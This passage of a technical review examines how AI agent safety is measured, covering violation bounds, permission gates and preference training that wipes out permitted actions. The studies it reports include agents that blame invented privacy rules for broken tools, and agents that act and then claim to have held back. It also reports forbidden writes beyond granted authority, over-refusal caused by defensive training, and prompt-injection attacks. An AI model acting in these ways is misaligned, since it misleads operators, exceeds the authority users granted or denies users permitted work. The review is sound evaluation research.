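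Some agents instead blamed a privacy or security rule, though no such rule appeared in the tool descriptions or the standard instructions. Under those instructions, this happened in one of 396 valid runs (0.25%). Singh then added a sentence telling the agents to prioritize privacy and data security and not to share restricted information, and the rate rose to 15 in 380 (3.95%). Nine of the 15 cases involved medical records. In one, a model attributed its failure to retrieve a patient's allergy history to "privacy and security protocols", although the tool had returned nothing usable.

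Singh calls these replies unfaithful safety refusals. An operator reading them would think the agent was following policy and might never learn that the database connection was broken. The finding is limited to older models, from the GPT-4o and Llama 3 families. Every run used a broken tool, so the experiment can't show whether the agents would have given the same excuse if they had received a complete record. The added sentence also gave the agents some grounds for caution about medical data, though it didn't forbid any of the lookups.

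A much more common failure in Singh's tests was treating the empty result as real information, which happened in 56.6% of valid runs under the standard instructions. This broad category includes both replies like "there is no profile data available" and invented balances.

Other studies found agents whose words didn't match their actions. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), models refused unsafe requests in chat but, when they had tools, made the corresponding tool call for up to 66% of those requests. Among runs in which the agent should have abstained, Liu and colleagues found 115 (2.6%) where it took the action and then claimed to have held back. In another 17.8%, it withheld the action without saying that it had stopped.

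An agent's stated reason for not acting is weak evidence of the actual cause. Testers can compare it with the tool results in the trajectory, and Singh proposes an automatic check that flags replies mentioning privacy or authorization after an empty result. But the check relies on a word list and missed the one unfaithful refusal under the standard instructions, in which the model cited the limits of its functions. Repeating the task with a working tool would be more informative. If the agent then completes it, the supposed privacy rule wasn't the obstacle.

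### Competence, restraint and resistance

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that the usual way of scoring agent safety is too crude to capture such differences. It gives credit for refusing a malicious request and for complying with a benign one. They propose measuring three properties separately:

- Competence: the action accomplishes what the user intended.
- Restraint: the action uses no more authority than the user granted.
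- Resistance: the agent isn't obeying a malicious request or instructions that an attacker planted in material it reads.

A refuse-or-comply score depends only on whether the agent refused and whether the request was benign or malicious, so it can't measure restraint. If a user asks for one folder to be cleaned up, an agent that opens only that folder and one that takes control of the whole account have both complied. The score also merges competence with resistance, because an agent that refuses more often looks more resistant while doing less of its work.

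The DevOps results support the criticism about restraint. All the instructions in that benchmark are benign, so a refuse-or-comply score would reward every action. If it counted each run without an action as a refusal, OpenCode with DeepSeek would score 83% and Claude Code with Haiku 48%, even though more than half of each agent's actions were oversteps. Haiku would also lose points for asking which object the user meant.

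PhoneSafety shows how an agent's inability to act can be mistaken for refusal. In the 192 scorable cases with a harmful instruction, AutoGLM proposed to continue with the task in 33.3%, refused in 16.1%, and did neither in the remaining 50.6%. Counting every case without compliance as a refusal would give it a refusal rate of 66.7%, about four times the actual rate.

A violation rate can measure restraint but not competence. Restraint in Li and Zhao's sense is a prohibition, so agent B would get full marks for it, and for resistance too. Only its competence score would show that customers weren't getting their refunds. But over-refusal, incapacity and needless deferral would all produce the same scores, with zero for competence and full marks for restraint and resistance. Finding the cause would take a further test, such as giving the agent an easier version of the task or answering its question.

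The proposal also counts correct refusals as failures, because Li and Zhao define "action alignment" as having all three properties at once. If a customer asks for a refund on day 40, for example, no action can both give the customer what they want and stay within the policy. The definition works for tasks that have a permitted way to finish, but requests that the agent should decline need a separate score.

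Li and Zhao make the stronger claim that training can't make a model stay within its authority, because the text it reads doesn't contain the limits. This doesn't fit PhoneSafety, where the model receives a rule about what it may do without asking, or the refund desk, where the agent can look up the delivery date. It fits the vaguest DevOps instructions better. If the user asks for the removal of "the old one" and three objects qualify, even a well-trained agent can't work out which one it may delete, but it can learn to recognize that the information is missing and ask for it.

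## What a count of zero violations does and does not show

An agent with no violations in a test may still have a violation rate above zero, because the test covers only some of the situations the agent will meet. A count of zero does set an upper bound on the rate, but only for situations like those in the test. The bound depends on how many opportunities the agent had to break a rule.

### The bound for zero events

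Suppose an agent breaks the policy with probability p at each opportunity, and its behavior at one opportunity has no bearing on the others. Its chance of getting through n opportunities without a violation is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

An agent with a higher violation rate than this would record zero violations less than one time in 20. For n above about 30, the rate is close to 3/n, an approximation that Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) called the rule of three.

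*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) used the rule to warn surgeons about reports of keyhole operations. None of the published series reported a death or lost limb from an injured major blood vessel. The upper bounds on the risk still ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, because some series were far larger than others.

At the refund desk, agents B and D each received 20 requests for a forbidden write. Neither agent carried one out, so the upper bound on each agent's violation rate is 13.9% (the rule of three gives 15%). Dividing by all 100 tasks would lower the bound to 3%, but the other 80 customers asked for nothing forbidden, so their tasks weren't opportunities for a violation.

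Agent A made one forbidden write in the same 20 opportunities. If its true violation rate is 5%, it would commit no violations in 36% of such tests, so a shop that rejects A and accepts D on this evidence may be responding to luck. The shop would need 299 opportunities without a violation to bring the upper bound on an agent's violation rate below 1%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the same calculation for tests that try to get harmful replies out of a model. If a model gives no harmful replies to 520 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful replies is 0.57%. But a model that replies harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 would still give no harmful replies in 59% of such tests.

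### What agent B's zero is evidence for

B's record is evidence that it rarely makes forbidden writes. If it made them at half of its opportunities, its chance of making none in 20 would be less than one in a million.

The same record is no evidence that B can tell a permitted write from a forbidden one. Kaur measures the strength of a result by dividing its probability under one hypothesis by its probability under another. Suppose one hypothesis is that B never writes and the other is that it applies the policy perfectly. Zero violations is certain under both, so the ratio is 1 and the result favors neither. Another 10,000 forbidden requests could lower the upper bound to 0.03%, but the ratio would still be 1. The permitted requests do distinguish the hypotheses, because an agent that applied the policy perfectly would have made 20 writes and B made none.

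Counting per write gives different bounds. D made 10 writes, none of them forbidden, so the upper bound on its rate per write is 26%. B made no writes, and (1 − p)^0 equals 1 whatever p is, so its record doesn't rule out any rate, even 100%. The same is true of the trained agent with 0 violations in 0 writes and of a phone agent whose conditional safety score is undefined.

The rate per opportunity is the chance that a customer who asks for a forbidden write gets it, while the rate per write also depends on how many permitted writes the agent makes.

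### Repeated runs of one task

Agents don't behave identically every time, so testers often run each task more than once. If the shop ran its 20 forbidden requests five times each and found no violations, it might put n = 100 into the formula and get a bound of 3%. But that bound assumes 100 independent trials, and repeated runs of the same task aren't independent. Suppose the agent misreads dates that customers write in one unusual format. It would probably fail most runs of any task containing such a date, but if none of the 20 tasks contains one, repeating them won't reveal the fault.

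The correlation ρ measures how similar runs of the same task are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if they always agree. With m runs per task, n total runs provide about as much information as n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent runs.

*ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark for office agents, reports a correlation of 0.48 from a pilot. At that value, the shop's 100 runs would be equivalent to about 34 independent ones, and the upper bound would be between 8% and 9%. Kaur considers using this smaller number a rough approximation and recommends publishing two bounds, an exact one that treats the runs as independent and one from a statistical model of the correlation.

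Adding more runs per task soon stops helping, because one task's runs can't be worth more than 1/ρ independent runs, or about two if ρ is 0.48. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that repeats added even less when language models rated the same item ten times. On one benchmark, the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Agents using tools may vary more than models giving ratings, so testers should estimate the correlation from their own runs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that perfectly correlated results count as a single observation. If each task's runs were perfectly correlated, the shop would be back to 20 trials and a bound of 14%.

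Treating each task as one trial is the cautious choice. *ClawsBench* does this by averaging the runs of each task, then repeatedly drawing random samples of tasks to see how much the overall average varies. This method fails when there are no violations, because every sample also averages zero and the estimated uncertainty is therefore zero. The exact formula, with n as the number of tasks, avoids this problem.

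Choosing the wrong unit can change a conclusion. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied the software that grades code written by agents. They regraded 281 code changes that a benchmark had accepted, this time with network access switched off, to see whether the grader would reject at least 3%. It rejected none, but switching off network access could not affect the grading of 222 of the changes, so only the other 59 could have had a different result.

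| What counts as a trial | Trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Every code change | 281 | 1.1% |
| Code changes that the setting could affect | 59 | 4.95% |
| Tasks those changes came from | 25 | 11.29% |

Only the bound in the first row would exclude a rate of 3%, but that row includes code changes that the setting couldn't affect. Ding and colleagues calculate the other two bounds and conclude that they would have needed 99 affected code changes without a rejection to exclude that rate. A permission test can have the same flaw if it counts runs in which the agent crashed before reaching the forbidden request.

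Readers often can't make such corrections from published results. Kaur reviewed nine safety disclosures about leading models and found only one result that gave the exact numerator and denominator for a rate of harmful replies, and none that gave the correlation.

### Denominators that depend on the agent

Testers decide how many tasks to run, but the agent decides how many tool calls and writes to make, and sometimes whether to start a task. A rate per tool call, per write or per started task can therefore change because the agent acts less.

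*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) divides the number of runs with a violation by the number in which the model gave a usable answer. This leaves out runs that the model refused to start, which favors models that refuse hard tasks. Suppose a model would commit violations in 10 of 20 hard tasks and 4 of 80 easy ones, or 14% overall. If it refuses all the hard tasks, its rate drops to 5% (4 of 80). Including the refused tasks in the denominator lowers it further, to 4% (4 of 100). Readers therefore need the number of unanswered runs, which the benchmark reports beside each rate.

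Excluding runs without tool calls can also remove most of the difference between models. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) asked six models for data that their assigned roles didn't permit them to access. Under neutral instructions, the share of runs without a forbidden call ranged from 21% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Claude made no tool calls in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, that share ranged only from 11% to 24% across the six models.

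Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's lead comes mainly from avoiding tools. Good judgment could also explain their numbers, because all of these requests were for forbidden data and making no call was a correct response. Excluding runs without tool calls removes those in which a model declined at once. The benchmark also includes permitted requests, but they use these to check the scoring for false alarms, not to test which models do the permitted work.

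The evidence is clearer for DeepSeek, which was tested with and without an instruction to use tools proactively. With the instruction, the share of its runs without a forbidden call rose from 21% to 50%, but the share without any tool call also rose, from 7% to 35%. Among the runs with tool calls, the share without a forbidden one rose only from 14% to 22%, so most of the apparent improvement came from not using tools.

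### How the NOMOS gate changed the number of writes

NOMOS, the gate Yu and colleagues compiled from written policies, reduced the violation rate per write 26-fold on simulated airline tasks, but the agent also made only a third as many writes. Yu and colleagues point out that the rate covers "what the agent does when it does act, not how often it acts". Subtracting the violations from the writes gives a better idea of how much permitted work remained.

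| Tasks and model | Gate | Writes | Broke a rule | Broke no rule | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Gemma 4 | Off | 353 | 234 | 119 | 39.2% |
| Airline, Gemma 4 | On | 116 | 3 | 113 | 47.6% |
| Retail, Gemma 4 | Off | 611 | 188 | 423 | 52.4% |
| Retail, Gemma 4 | On | 582 | 40 | 542 | 50.2% |
| Airline, Llama 3.3 | Off | 413 | 359 | 54 | 22.8% |
| Airline, Llama 3.3 | On | 28 | 2 | 26 | 46.8% |

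For Gemma on the airline tasks, almost all the writes lost with the gate were violations. Writes that broke no rule fell only from 119 to 113. But if one confirmation may cover a batch of changes, about 223 of the original writes broke no rule, and the gate roughly halved that number.

The size of the improvement also depends on whether violations are counted per write or per run. On the airline tasks, violations fell 26-fold per write but 78-fold per run, because Gemma made fewer writes in the same 250 runs. On the retail tasks, the number of writes barely changed, so the two reductions are almost equal (4.5-fold and 4.7-fold).

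Llama's results show how task success can hide a loss of activity. Its writes that broke no rule fell from 54 to 26, yet its success rate doubled. This was partly because forbidden writes had been leaving the database in the wrong state. With the gate on, Llama succeeded in 117 of 250 runs but made only 28 writes, so at least 89 successes involved no write. The airline test must therefore contain many tasks that an agent can pass without changing anything, like the refund desk's lookups and forbidden requests.

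### Where the gate cost nothing and where it cost most

The gate did not significantly reduce task success on the airline or retail tasks. Results differed on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in material the agent reads. Yu and colleagues also ran its ordinary tasks without attacks to see how much useful work the agent could still do with the gate on.

| AgentDojo tasks | Successful attacks, gate off → on | Ordinary tasks completed, gate off → on |
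|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Office workspace | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

On Slack, the gate stopped every attack but reduced completion of ordinary tasks by 76 percentage points. The drops on travel and banking were small enough to be due to chance.

Yu and colleagues trace most of the difference to where an action's target comes from. Their rules generally permit an agent to send a message or open a link only if the user named the recipient or address. In banking, the user has usually named the payee, or the payee is already in the transaction history. In Slack, much of the work involves links and channels that the agent finds by reading messages, such as a link to an article a colleague posted. An attacker's link also arrives in a message, so a rule that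 blocks it also blocks the colleague's link.

This drawback comes from the rule, so adjusting the gate can't remove it. Yu and colleagues wrote the AgentDojo policies because the benchmark has none. If an operator wants to forbid every target that the user didn't name, the gate works as intended and the policy is unsuitable for chat work. If the operator would permit the colleague's link, the gate has caused a behavioral collapse, though the attack success rate is zero in both cases.

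### Attempted and completed violations

With the gate on, Gemma made 116 airline writes, 3 of which were violations, and the gate blocked another 226 attempted writes. If all 226 count as attempted violations, 229 of 342 attempts (67%) broke the policy, almost the same as the 66.3% without the gate. The comparison is rough because an agent may retry a blocked call and because the gate sometimes blocked permitted cabin upgrades. Still, the gate seems to have prevented forbidden writes without making Gemma much less likely to attempt them.

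In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) measured attempted and completed violations separately. They gave two older models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, access to a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting larger sums. They counted attempts in a version where the bank blocked forbidden transfers, and completed violations in a version where it let them through. On requests that required some arithmetic first, Llama attempted a violation in 82% of cases and completed one in 41%.

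The experiment also included a version without tools, in which the models could only describe what they would do. Llama never recommended breaking the rules in that version, but with tools its violation rate ranged from 12% to 85%, depending on the type of request. Its zero violations without tools were a poor predictor of its behavior with them, because without tools it could not make a forbidden transfer.

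Blocking forbidden calls had no detectable effect on how often models attempted them in Cartagena and Teixeira's tests either, although the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than about 10 percentage points. Their gate did reduce the share of runs in which personal data appeared in the agent's reply for all six models, by 6 to 31 percentage points under neutral instructions.

Reading a model's replies cannot replace either count. Cartagena and Teixeira found 219 runs in which a model refused the request in words but had made a forbidden call, even though its instructions stressed safety.

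An operator needs to count both completed violations and attempts. Completed violations measure the agent and its gate together, which is what matters to customers as long as the gate works. Attempts indicate what could happen if the gate has a gap or someone removes it, but they don't always predict what an agent would do without a gate. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's transcripts, Claude recognized an attempt to manipulate it but made forbidden calls anyway, reasoning that the access controls would decide whether the user had permission. An agent that relies on a gate this way might be more careful without one, or it might assume a gate exists when there is none.

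Benchmarks can also count attempts as completed violations. AgentDojo scored the sequence of calls the agent had issued, so it recorded a successful attack in 11 of Llama's gated Slack runs even though the gate had blocked every forbidden call in them.

### Violations that outcome checks miss

Many tests check only the final result, such as the answer the agent submits or the state of a database, so they miss violations that don't affect that result.

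*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in security testing, where a client hires someone to look for weaknesses but puts certain systems or actions off limits. In each of its 30 tasks, the agent is asked for information that it can obtain only by crossing the client's limits, so a correct answer shows that it committed a violation. If the agent doesn't submit the correct answer, another model reads the whole trajectory and looks for forbidden actions.

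Across 1,440 runs with eight models, checking the answers revealed 227 violations. Reading the trajectories revealed another 331, or 59% of all 558. In 46 of those 331 runs, the agent obtained the information by forbidden means but never submitted it. In the other 285, it crossed a limit without obtaining the information, sometimes because its forbidden request failed.

A human expert checked 100 verdicts from the model that read the trajectories. The model had missed no violations, but 14 of the 50 runs it flagged contained none. At that error rate, about 240 of the 331 extra violations would be real, and checking answers alone would still miss about half of all violations.

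Outcome checks are especially misleading for weak models, which may cross a limit and then fail to finish the task. Trinity Large Thinking and Nemotron 3 Ultra each completed only 12.2% of the tasks when nothing was off limits. In 180 runs with the limits in place, each model submitted 8 answers that proved a violation, or 4.4%. Including violations found in the trajectories raises the rate to 13.3% for Trinity and 24.4% for Nemotron. The difference between the two models could be chance, but both rates are at least three times the rate from answers alone.

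ScopeBench tasks have no permitted way to finish, so an agent that did nothing would have no violations. Caldwell and colleagues also ran agents without limits on their actions, which tests whether an agent can do the work but not whether it keeps doing the permitted part once some actions are off limits.

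## How training against violations removes permitted actions

On the airline tasks, the NOMOS gate stopped most forbidden writes but didn't seem to make the agent much less likely to attempt them. To change the agent itself, a developer can train it on the gate's decisions, as Yu did with NOMOS gates in a method called Policy-Verified Self-Training. Violations fell sharply, but so did some of the permitted work, and the published results show where.

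### How the gate's decisions become training data

Yu trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on banking, travel and office tasks from AgentDojo, the benchmark with planted attacks. About 30% of the user requests were kept for testing. The training works as follows:

1. The model attempts the training tasks several times, with and without attacks. This produced 2,351 trajectories.
2. The gate replays each trajectory. Before each tool call, it works out what was known at that point, such as which recipients the user had named, and records whether it would have refused the call.
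3. A trajectory that completes its task without a refused call becomes a positive example. The model first learns to imitate 158 of these.
4. A positive example is then paired with a trajectory from the same task that does contain a refused call. The positive example is the "chosen" one and the other is the "rejected" one.
5. The rejected trajectory is cut off right after the turn with the first refused call, so the record ends at the violation.
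6. The model trains on 113 such pairs, which makes the chosen trajectory more likely relative to the rejected one.

Suppose a traveler asks for a hotel recommendation, and a review contains a planted instruction to book a different hotel. In the chosen trajectory, the agent reads the reviews and answers the question. The rejected trajectory may start the same way but ends with the agent booking the attacker's hotel.

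The last step uses direct preference optimization (DPO). For a chosen trajectory c and a rejected trajectory r, it minimizes

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − log(π(r)/π₀(r))])

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a trajectory, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, and β is a constant, set to 0.1. σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the gap between the two logarithms grows.

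### Fewer violations and missing writes

On the test tasks, the share of trajectories with a violation fell from 37.2% to 10.3%, and successful attacks fell from 12.4% to 0.5%. Overall task success rose from 35.5% to 39.9%. The improvement also held for a style of attack that the model had not seen in training.

The gate's decisions were important to this result. When Yu used failed trajectories without violations as the rejected examples, 31.9% of test trajectories still contained a violation. The figure was 20.2% when the rejected examples were failures picked without the gate, about 55% of which happened to contain violations.

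The results for each set of tasks are less even. This table gives percentages before and after training. The last row averages three training runs, and the other rows come from one.

| Tasks | Trajectories with a violation | Task success | Success on tasks that need a write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 37.8 → 0.0 | 40.0 → 40.0 | 25.0 → 25.0 |
| Travel | 45.2 → 0.0 | 33.3 → 16.7 | 64.3 → 0.0 |
| Office workspace | 34.8 → 14.1 | 34.8 → 46.0 | 12.9 → 23.7 |
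| All three | 37.2 → 10.3 | 35.5 → 39.9 | 21.5 → 21.1 |

On travel tasks, the agent stopped violating the policy but also stopped completing any task that needed a write. The pooled success rate on tasks that needed a write barely changed, because the agent improved on office tasks, which were more numerous. Someone who checked only violations, overall success and pooled write success would have missed the failure on travel tasks.

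Only two requests in the travel test need a write, in both cases to create a calendar event. Each was combined with seven attacks. The untrained model succeeded in 9 of these 14 runs and the trained model in none. Tool-call counts show that the trained model never created a calendar event. In the other 28 travel runs, successes rose from 5 to 7 after training. Two requests and one training run are a small basis for estimating how common such losses are.

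| Tool | Does a rule restrict it? | Allowed calls per 100 trajectories | Refused calls per 100 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send money (banking) | Yes | 24.4 → 2.2 | 91.1 → 0.0 |
| Create calendar event (travel) | Yes | 16.7 → 0.0 | 21.4 → 0.0 |
| Create calendar event (office) | Yes | 3.2 → 0.0 | 25.8 → 8.6 |
| Create file (office) | No | 8.4 → 8.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Append to file (office) | No | 9.0 → 8.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

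The agent became less likely to use tools that the gate sometimes blocked, but it didn't avoid writes in general, since it kept using the two file tools, which no rule restricts. The drop in banking payments may have done less harm than it appears to, because some of the allowed payments were requested by attackers and went to payees already in the account history. Success on banking tasks that need a write didn't change.

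Some of the lost travel work may be due to preference training on these tasks in general, rather than to training against violations. Overall travel success also fell, from 33.3% to 23.8%, in the version whose rejected examples contained no violations.

The same avoidance also affects how often the gate intervenes, a measure that an operator might rely on. With the gate on, the share of trajectories in which it intervened fell from 39.2% to 8.8%. Forbidden attempts did fall, but an agent that avoids a tool altogether also triggers the gate less often.

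### An airline agent that stopped writing

The collapse was complete on simulated airline tasks. Yu applied preference training to a model already trained on successful trajectories, using handwritten rules to choose the rejected examples. Yu then ran each model three times on 20 test tasks.

| Model | Task success | Writes per simulation | Violations per write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.7% | 3.20 | 88.5% |
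| Parent, trained on successful trajectories | 40.0% | 0.78 | 46.8% |
| After preference training | 31.7% | 0.00 | 0 of 0 |
| After preference training without the rules' verdicts | 30.0% | 0.40 | 41.7% |

The model in the third row made no writes in 60 simulations. It succeeded in 19 of them, all on tasks that need no write. A developer who compared it with the untrained model would see success rise by 10 percentage points and violations disappear. The developer would notice the loss only by comparing the model with its parent, which succeeded in 24 simulations, or by counting writes.

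The trained models had seen some of the test tasks in earlier training, so their success rates are probably higher than they would be on new tasks. This exposure doesn't explain the missing writes and, if anything, makes them more surprising.

Yu attributes the collapse to the rejected examples, which were largely the kinds of write that the tasks require. A forbidden write usually fails the task anyway, and 95–99% of successful trajectories were already free of violations, so the rules added little information about which successes to imitate and mostly supplied examples of writes to avoid. The version trained without the rules' verdicts also made only about half as many writes as its parent, so training on failures can discourage writing even when they aren't selected for violations.

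### Permitted and forbidden examples of the same action

An agent can't learn when to use a tool if it only sees the tool misused. Suppose every refund in the refund desk's training data was issued more than 30 days after delivery, which is forbidden. The rules "never issue a refund" and "never issue a late refund" fit these examples equally well. Adding more late refunds wouldn't help, because both rules would fit those too.

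According to Yu, a restricted action must appear in both permitted and forbidden contexts. Otherwise, preferences between whole trajectories can identify only the tool, not the boundary between its permitted and forbidden uses. Banking payments did not meet this condition. The collected trajectories without violations contained no legitimate use of the payment tool, and the trained agent largely stopped using it.

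But the condition isn't sufficient. The calendar tool had 25 legitimate uses in the collected travel trajectories, and the agent still stopped using it. That count covers 994 trajectories that weren't in the main training run, so the model may have learned from fewer than 25. To test whether the balance between rejected examples and legitimate uses was the problem, Yu rebuilt the pairs from the larger collection and limited each tool's rejected examples to twice its number of legitimate uses. Overall success rose to 43.9%, but the agent still solved none of the travel tasks that require a write.

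This may happen because a model can satisfy many pairs without learning when calendar use is permitted. If a traveler only wants information, the chosen trajectory doesn't use the calendar, while the rejected one uses it to create an attacker's event. Avoiding the calendar is enough to separate the two. Only pairs in which the chosen trajectory also creates an event train the model to keep using the tool.

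The loss function may also contribute. It depends on the gap between the changes in the chosen and rejected trajectories' probabilities, so the loss can fall while both trajectories become less likely. With β = 0.1, if the chosen trajectory's probability halves and the rejected one's falls to a hundredth of its original value, the loss still drops from 0.69 to about 0.52.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes how DPO tends to push the probabilities of both the preferred and dispreferred responses toward zero. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) studied this effect in experiments that trained on one prompt at a time. It included only runs in which the loss fell at every step, to rule out unstable training as the cause.

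A permitted calendar event and a forbidden one share the tool's name and most of their format, so training that makes the forbidden one less likely could easily make the permitted one less likely too. This is a plausible explanation for the missing calendar events, but Yu didn't test it, and the training included an extra term that rewards imitating the chosen trajectory, which should limit the effect.

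### When the gate refuses legitimate calls

Errors in the gate can also remove the permitted examples that training needs. Of the 570 successful trajectories in the training data, 71 contained a call the gate would refuse. In 26 of these, the refused call was the write the user had requested.

The payment tool shows how this leads to collapse. In one banking task, the agent has to pay an account whose number is printed in a bill. The gate refuses the payment because the user didn't type the number and the payee isn't in the account history. Payments in this task were the only successful uses of the payment tool in the collected data, and the refusals kept all of them out of the positive examples. The model therefore had no permitted payments to learn from in training, even though it had made some.

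The wrongly refused writes didn't become rejected examples either, because a pair needs a successful trajectory without violations from the same task, and these tasks had none. The damage came from the absence of these tasks from the training pairs.

The gate's errors also affect the evaluation. One of the two travel requests that need a write asks the agent to "add an event". The gate checks whether the user has requested a change by looking for any of 12 words or phrases, such as "schedule" and "update", but "add" isn't one of them. Any run that creates the requested event therefore counts as a violation, and an agent that stops creating it lowers its violation rate. Since the other request accounts for only 7 of the 14 runs, at least 2 of the untrained model's 9 successes must have counted as violations.

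Blocking these calls had a smaller effect than training. With the gate on, the untrained model still succeeded in 3 of the 14 runs, compared with none for the trained model without the gate.

Yu recommends replaying the untrained model's trajectories before training to confirm that the gate doesn't refuse any write that a task requires. This check takes little work, since the trajectories already exist, and it found all of the errors above. But the reported training used the faulty rules unchanged, so the results don't show how much of the collapse correct rules would have prevented.

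### The 41 matched contexts

Yu tested whether the agent had learned the policy or just avoided tools, using 41 partial trajectories from the training tasks. Each stops at a point where the agent could use a restricted tool on either a permitted or a forbidden target. The agent then produces its next turn, which can contain the permitted call, the forbidden call, or neither.

| Model | Permitted call | Forbidden call | Neither |
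|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8 | 23 | 10 |
| Trained on the gate's pairs | 10 | 0 | 31 |
| Same, but cut at a random turn | 7 | 0 | 34 |
| Rejected examples without violations | 9 | 18 | 14 |
| Rejected examples from successful attacks, cut at the first write | 17 | 6 | 18 |

Training on the gate's pairs eliminated all 23 forbidden calls. Permitted calls rose by only 2, while cases with neither call rose by 21, so the agent mostly replaced forbidden calls with no call.

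The agent learned to distinguish permitted from forbidden calls for payments and emails. All 10 of its permitted calls used these tools, and it made no forbidden ones. It made neither the permitted nor the forbidden call for hotel bookings and calendar events, so its behavior partially collapsed, like agent D's.

Cutting the rejected trajectory at the refused call may help preserve permitted actions, since the model made 10 permitted calls with that cut and 7 with a random one. Each cut was tested in only one training run, so the difference could be chance. The model in the last row made the most permitted calls, but also 6 forbidden ones.

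The test covers a single turn, so an agent that made neither a permitted nor a forbidden call might have acted later. Also, 13 of the 41 partial trajectories appeared among the rejected training examples, which makes zero forbidden calls less impressive. But Yu found a similar result with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, whose training examples didn't overlap with the test. Its forbidden calls fell from 8 to 0 and its permitted calls rose from 6 to 10, but its success rate on the full AgentDojo test fell from 48.6% to 38.0%.

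### Losses from other defensive training

Training that targets attacks directly can have the same effect. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) gave 97 ordinary agent tasks to models trained to resist planted instructions. They looked at the agent's first step, before it had read any outside material that could contain an attack. Models trained with SecAlign, a method that also uses preference pairs, refused at that step in 46–47% of tasks, compared with 0–1% for models without this training.

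A second method, StruQ, caused a different failure. Its models mostly didn't refuse, but 69–71% of their first steps were malformed and couldn't run. The SecAlign models over-refused, while the StruQ models were unable to act, and neither a refusal nor a malformed step could violate a permission. A later version, Meta SecAlign, refused none of the tasks and produced a valid first step in 94.8% of them. Its slightly newer base model may explain some of the improvement, but the result shows that defensive training doesn't have to cause either failure.

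The problem can also appear later in a task. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that a user has told to change a password without further help. The agent needs a verification code, which it can retrieve with its tools. The original model retrieves the code and finishes the task, but a model trained to resist planted instructions stops and asks the user for the code.

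Dhouib and colleagues suggest that training consistently discourages the model from following an attacker's directions in tool results but gives it little reason to follow legitimate directions there. The model can therefore do well in training by treating everything it reads as information and never as a reason to act.

Their alternative includes tasks that the agent can finish only by following legitimate guidance in a tool result. Whether or not an attack is present, it trains the model to behave as the original model did on a version of the task without the attack. On AgentDojo, this reduced the success rate of attacks on a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0% and lowered success on ordinary tasks by one percentage point. An earlier defense, SecAlign++, was equally effective against attacks but lowered success on ordinary tasks by seven points.

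### A penalty that preserved permitted actions

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that an agent can learn a limit without giving up the permitted action. In one of its environments, an agent completes computing jobs either locally or by sending requests to an external service. The instructions limit the number of external requests, but the software doesn't enforce the limit. Exceeding it gets more real work done, so rewarding work alone encourages violations.

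Shen trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B, in two ways. One version received only the reward for its work. The other received the same reward minus a fixed penalty of 1 if it had broken a rule at any point:

reward = task reward − λ × violation, with λ = 1

Here "violation" is 1 if the agent broke any rule and 0 otherwise. The test ran each task with a low limit and a higher one, keeping everything else the same, for a total of 48 runs at each limit.

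| Measure | Untrained | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low limit: runs with a violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Low limit: task completed without a violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| High limit: lawful use of the extra requests | 68.8% | 100% | 93.8% |
| High limit: average work completed (maximum 1) | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The third row shows the share of runs in which the agent made more requests than the low limit would have allowed but stayed within the higher one. An agent that had learned to avoid the external service would score zero there. The model trained with the penalty used this extra allowance in 45 of 48 runs, up from 33 before training. In one pair of runs, it made 9 requests when the low limit applied and 17 when the higher one did, breaking no rule in either.

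This also held for new tasks and wordings. The agent used the extra requests lawfully in 94 of 96 runs with a high limit, up from 52 before training. The penalty did reduce task completion somewhat. With the high limit, the agent completed all the possible work in 89.6% of runs, compared with 97.9% for the model trained only on task reward.

The penalty worked less well on a model that had already learned to break the limit. After further training with the penalty, 34 of 48 runs on the external-request tasks still contained a violation, compared with 44 without it.

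### Why the two methods may differ

Model size is unlikely to explain why the results differ from Yu's on travel and airline tasks, since both studies used small Qwen models. The two studies also define similar rewards. Yu's is task success minus a penalty for each refused call, but Yu uses it only to sort trajectories into chosen and rejected ones.

That sorting may matter because it removes the penalty for doing too little. Every rejected trajectory in the main experiment contains a refused call, so none is rejected merely for omitting a permitted one. Shen's reward, by contrast, is higher when the agent gets more work done, so an attempt that avoids the service will usually score below one that uses it as permitted. The training method compares several attempts at the same task and favors those with higher scores.

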